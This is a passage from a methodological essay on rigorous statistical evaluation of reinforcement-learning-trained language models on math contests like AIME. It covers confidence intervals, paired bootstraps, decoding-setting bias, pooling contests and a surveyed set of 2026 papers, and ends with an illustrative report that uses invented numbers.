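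The same paper reports the share of responses from which its parser could extract an answer, and the accuracy among those responses. These two figures require no extra computation and let readers check whether a gain comes from formatting. Balunovic and colleagues add a second check by a language model and inspect the response themselves when the model and the parser disagree. On a 30-problem contest, a parser that always misreads the answer to one problem can lower a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

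Tu and colleagues also want papers to report how often a model declines to answer and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 left 81, so part of a higher score could come from attempting more questions. This matters less on AIME, where a guess is rarely correct.

### Tuned or shared decoding settings

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping those values across all tests. Tu and colleagues require a shared decoding setup. A shared temperature can favor one model, especially when RL has made its output less varied, but separate tuning means the models differ in more than their training.

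Tuned settings are more relevant to someone choosing a model to use, because they can tune it themselves. Shared settings are closer to a controlled experiment, if the chosen values don't suit one model better than another. Balunovic and colleagues take a third approach and use the settings each model's developer recommends, without further tuning. A newly trained research model has no recommended settings, but it could use those of the model it was trained from.

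Tuning on the test problems inflates the score in the same way as choosing a checkpoint by its test score. If 11 temperatures are equally good and each gets ten runs, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points per run, the highest mean score will be 2.8 points too high on average. If researchers tune only the new method, this whole bias is added to its lead. Hochlehnert and colleagues published temperature experiments on three test sets, all of which they also used in their final comparison.

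Researchers could remove the bias by choosing each model's temperature on a separate tuning set, such as AIME 2022 and 2023, and then running the test contests only at that temperature. Trying five temperatures with 16 answers to each of those 60 problems takes 4,800 answers per model. Researchers should also report results at one temperature shared by all models, which takes at most one more evaluation per model. If a method leads with only one of the tuned and shared temperatures, its lead probably depends too much on decoding to be credited to the training algorithm.

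### Problems as the unit of analysis

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) warn, as Miller does, against counting repeated answers as independent problems. They generated 50 answers to each of 90 problems and state that error estimates and significance tests should treat the problem as the main unit.

Their published error bars don't follow this principle. Their method, which trains one model to imitate several specialists, raised the average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 from 71.1% to 74.5%. The standard errors are 0.27 and 0.19 points, which makes the gain look like ten standard errors. But these errors come from five repeated evaluations on the same 90 problems, so they leave out data noise. (Another of their tables gives 0.42 for the same trained model and score.)

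If we treat problems as the unit and use Wang's U-shaped curve, the standard error of the gain depends on the correlation between the models' success rates. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 1.6 points and the gain is barely significant. At 0.99, it is 0.8 points and the evidence for a gain is strong. Jang and colleagues could use the answers they already have to check which correlation is more accurate.

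*Adaptive Pullback* (2026), another distillation paper, uses a method that does treat problems as the unit, called a paired bootstrap. For a 30-problem contest, it works as follows:

1. Draw 30 problems at random from the contest, allowing repeats.
2. For each drawn problem, take all the existing answers from both models.
3. Calculate the difference between the models' average scores.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the middle 95% of the differences.

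Because all the answers to a problem stay together, the interval reflects both data noise and prediction noise. With 30 problems, it is about 6% too narrow, a minor flaw. The paper also states that its intervals exclude variation between training runs.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) applies the same method to GRPO and Cue-GRPO, a variant that shifts credit toward rarer kinds of correct solution. Each model answered each of 90 AIME problems 256 times. Cue-GRPO had more correct answers on 29 problems, GRPO had more on 15, and they tied on 46. On average, Cue-GRPO gave 2.52 more correct answers per problem, a lead of 1.0 percentage point with an interval of 0.4 to 1.6.

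The standard error here is about 0.3 points, compared with 1.4 in the evenly spread example with the same numbers of problems and answers. Many of the ties are probably problems that neither model ever solved. If both models average about 8%, as models in the paper's other experiments do, Wang's curve implies a correlation of roughly 0.99. This is some evidence that close variants of GRPO can produce models similar enough for small gains to be detectable.

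Cue-GRPO's gain over GRPO is significant only as a difference between two trained models. If training runs vary by 0.7 points, as in Yeo and colleagues' experiments, two runs of the same algorithm would typically differ by about as much as these two models do.

The bootstrap also works for pass@k, where the intervals tend to be wider. Zhang and colleagues resampled 120 AIME problems and found a difference of 5.2 points in pass@1 between two modified versions of their base model, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.6. Another pair of models differed by 6.1 points in pass@256, with an interval of 0.8 to 11.0.

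### What evalci computes

Researchers don't need to program these methods themselves. The evalci library by Chandrahas takes a table with one row per answer, listing the problem, the model and the score. It can calculate

- Wilson, exact or bootstrap intervals for one model's score
- paired tests of the difference between two models
- intervals that keep repeated answers to a problem together
- the number of problems needed for a given power
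- comparisons among many models, corrected for the number of tests.

One of the paired tests is a permutation test. If two models are equally good, the difference on each problem is as likely to favor one as the other. The program therefore flips the signs of the differences and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one. For up to 12 problems, it tries every combination of signs, but 30 problems have more than a billion combinations, so it takes a random sample. With avg@32, the user should test the 30 differences between per-problem averages.

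The correction for multiple tests matters because results tables contain so many comparisons. Eight methods form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference would be 76%. Holm's procedure limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the first by the number of tests and each later one by one fewer than the last. No adjusted value may be smaller than the one before it. The library also offers the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

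Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after the correction. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, or 2.2 to 2.4 standard errors, so all three would have been significant without it. A paired test might have detected them.

A paper that claims only that its new method beats seven rivals needs to correct for seven comparisons, not 28.

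### Pooling contests

Better analysis can't make up for having only 30 problems. Five contests of that size, such as AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AIME 2026, HMMT 2025 and BRUMO 2025, provide 150. Using all five shrinks standard errors by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. In the worked example with 32 answers per problem and a correlation of 0.9, the minimum detectable effect falls from 8.4 points to 3.8. At a correlation of 0.99, it falls from 5.6 to 2.5. But each model then has to produce 4,800 answers instead of 960.

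Balunovic and colleagues found correlations above 80% between the rankings of models on AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, which supports pooling the three contests. But their models ranged from very weak to very strong, and such a group would rank similarly on almost any two mathematics tests. Two variants of GRPO might still rank differently on contests with different mixes of topics, so papers should also report one method's lead over the other on each contest.

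When the test sets differ in size, an average that gives each set equal weight needs its own standard error. For B sets, it is

SE(average) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_B²) / B

*Residual Advantage* averages scores on MATH-500 and two AIME contests, giving each of the three tests equal weight. If all three behave like the worked example, the difference between two models has a standard error of 0.7 points on MATH-500, 3.0 on each AIME contest and 1.4 on the average. Giving all 560 problems equal weight would reduce the error of the average to 0.7. The three-test average is only as precise as a test of about 131 problems, and the 60 AIME problems produce 97% of its variance. Researchers may still prefer it, because MATH-500 would largely determine the result if every problem had equal weight.

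Papers also need to identify the version of each set, since "AMC 2023" can mean 40 problems or, as in *Guided-RLVR* (2026), 83.

### MathArena's intervals and saturated contests

MathArena, run by Balunovic and colleagues, publishes 95% intervals for both accuracy and rank. Each model answers every problem four times. The accuracy interval treats all the answers as independent, so for AIME the variance is p(1 − p)/120. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, scored 20.0 ± 7.2% on AIME 2025. Under Wang's curve, that margin is too wide for a claim about these 30 problems alone, where the correct margin would be about 5 points, and too narrow for a claim about AIME problems in general, where it would be about 11.

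MathArena computes a model's rank interval by comparing it with every other model in a paired permutation test. In a ranking of 50 models, if three are significantly better than the model and ten are significantly worse, its interval runs from 4th to 40th. The test pairs individual answers rather than per-problem averages, so these intervals are probably also somewhat too narrow for claims about new problems.

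Balunovic and colleagues conclude that MathArena can reliably distinguish most models. That is fair for models whose AIME scores run from 3% to 95%, but RLVR papers usually compare models that are much closer. Eight models with AIME scores between 48.3% and 55.0% all had rank intervals that started between 33 and 36 and ended at 43, so the test couldn't establish an order among them despite a spread of nearly seven points.

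By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later account of MathArena. The paper concludes that these contests no longer separate leading models but remain useful for testing smaller models and new methods.

Harder problems wouldn't help most RLVR comparisons. MathArena's Apex set has 12 problems from 2025 contests that every model tested in August 2025 failed, and its Apex Shortlist has 48 that at least one model failed. By May 2026, the best scores had reached 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters would probably score close to zero on Apex whichever method trained it, so the scores would barely differ between methods.

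Even a milder floor effect makes improvements harder to detect. If training multiplies the odds of success by 1.2, a success rate of 50% rises by 4.5 percentage points, but a rate of 5% rises by only 0.9. Detecting the smaller rise takes more than four times as many answers. Success rates near 95% have the same problem.

### Fresh problems and enough of them

New contests are the simplest protection against memorized answers, but only a few suitable ones appear each year. In 2025, AIME, HMMT, BRUMO and CMIMC together provided 130 problems with final answers. In the worked example, that is enough to detect a 4-point gain.

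Programs can generate far more problems, but the number of problems can overstate the test's precision. Suppose a program makes 1,000 problems from 20 templates, 50 from each, and the models' differences on problems from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The test is then about as precise as one with 39 unrelated problems. Resampling whole templates instead of individual problems would give a confidence interval that accounts for this correlation. Generated problems may also cover only a narrow skill, such as arithmetic in RandomCalculation.

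Language models can help people write more varied questions. For MathArena's ArXivMath, a model drafts questions from the abstracts of new research papers and checks that the questions are clear and can't be derived from earlier work. A person then reviews them. Papers from January to April 2026 yielded 103 questions. These are research-level, so they are probably too hard for the small models in most RLVR experiments.

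A large set of problems can give a better estimate than a small fresh set, even if some of its problems have leaked. In the worked example, the standard error of a lead is 3.0 points on one fresh contest and 1.3 on five pooled contests. If leaked problems bias the pooled lead by less than about 2.7 points, the pooled estimate will typically be closer to the truth. The bias may well be smaller than that when both methods start from the same checkpoint. But a confidence interval doesn't include this bias, and adding more leaked problems doesn't reduce it.

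Researchers who use older checkpoints can often find test problems that are newer than the model and numerous enough to detect small gains. Six contests took place after DeepSeek-AI released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: AIME, HMMT, BRUMO and CMIMC in 2025, then AIME and HMMT in 2026. They contain 193 problems, enough to detect a gain of 3.3 points in the worked example. The RL training data must also be older than the contests. For the first Qwen3 models, released in the spring of 2025, the two 2026 contests are the safer choice. Their 63 problems are enough to detect a gain of 5.8 points.

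### Practice in 2026

Nine papers from August to November 2026 give a rough idea of which standards researchers have adopted. All nine describe how they score individual problems, so they are probably more careful than most. Eight appear above, and the ninth is *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which trains models without answer labels. A dash means the paper's description of its evaluation mentions none.

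| Paper | Answers per AIME problem | Interval that resamples problems | Training runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Peek at the Answer* | 16 | – | – |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | 256 | Yes | 1 in the ablations |
| *When Clipping Reverses Correction* | 12 | – | 1 |
| *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* | 16 | – | 1 |
| *Guided-RLVR* | 128 | – | – |
| *Residual Advantage* | 8 | – | 3, if its seeds are training seeds |
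| Zhang and colleagues | 16 or more | Yes | – |
| *Adaptive Pullback* | 16 | Yes | More than one |
| *Shuffled OPSD* | 12 | – | – |

Sampling several answers per problem seems to be common practice, at least among careful papers. All nine papers here do it, and five call the result avg@k. Only three report intervals computed by resampling the problems, and at most two seem to have trained each method more than once. These descriptions don't show how many also tested a second model family.

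Cost can explain why repeated training is rare, but not why intervals are rare. Researchers could calculate intervals for the other six papers from the answers they already have. Perhaps some don't know the method, or expect the intervals to make their gains look uncertain.

### A specimen report

In a comparison with invented numbers, researchers train a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times each with GRPO and a new method, X, using the same three training seeds for both. Each of the six resulting models answers the 193 newer contest problems 16 times. Before training, they assume a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 3.5 points.

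For each problem, they subtract GRPO's average over its 48 answers from X's. The 193 differences average 2.3 points and have a standard deviation of 12, so the standard error from problems is 12/√193, or 0.86. The three pairs of training runs give leads of 2.9, 1.6 and 2.4 points, with a standard error of 0.38. The combined standard error is

√(0.86² + 0.38²) = 0.94 points

and the 95% interval is 2.3 ± 1.8. This calculation counts the prediction noise twice, which makes the interval slightly too wide. On the other hand, three runs give only a rough estimate of training variation. The published report could read:

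> Method X scored 24.6% and GRPO 22.3% on 193 problems from six contests, a lead of 2.3 points (95% interval 0.5 to 4.1, including variation between problems and training runs). X did better on 84 problems, worse on 61 and equally well on 48. It led by 2.9, 1.6 and 2.4 points in the three pairs of training runs. The planned test had 80% power to detect a gain of 3.5 points. All runs used the same starting model, training problems and number of sampled answers, and stopped at step 300. Tuning on AIME 2022 and 2023 gave a temperature of 0.8 for X and 0.6 for GRPO. With both at 0.6, X led by 1.9 points (0.1 to 3.7). The parser found an answer in 98.1% of X's responses and 97.8% of GRPO's. X was the best of six variants on a separate validation set, and the three reported runs used new seeds. With random rewards, X led GRPO by 0.2 points (−1.6 to 2.0). The main result excludes AIME 2024, which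 the starting model may have memorized and on which X led by 4.4 points. With OLMo2-7B as the starting model, X led by 0.7 points (−1.2 to 2.6), so it is unclear whether the gain extends to a second model family. The code, prompts and all answers are public.
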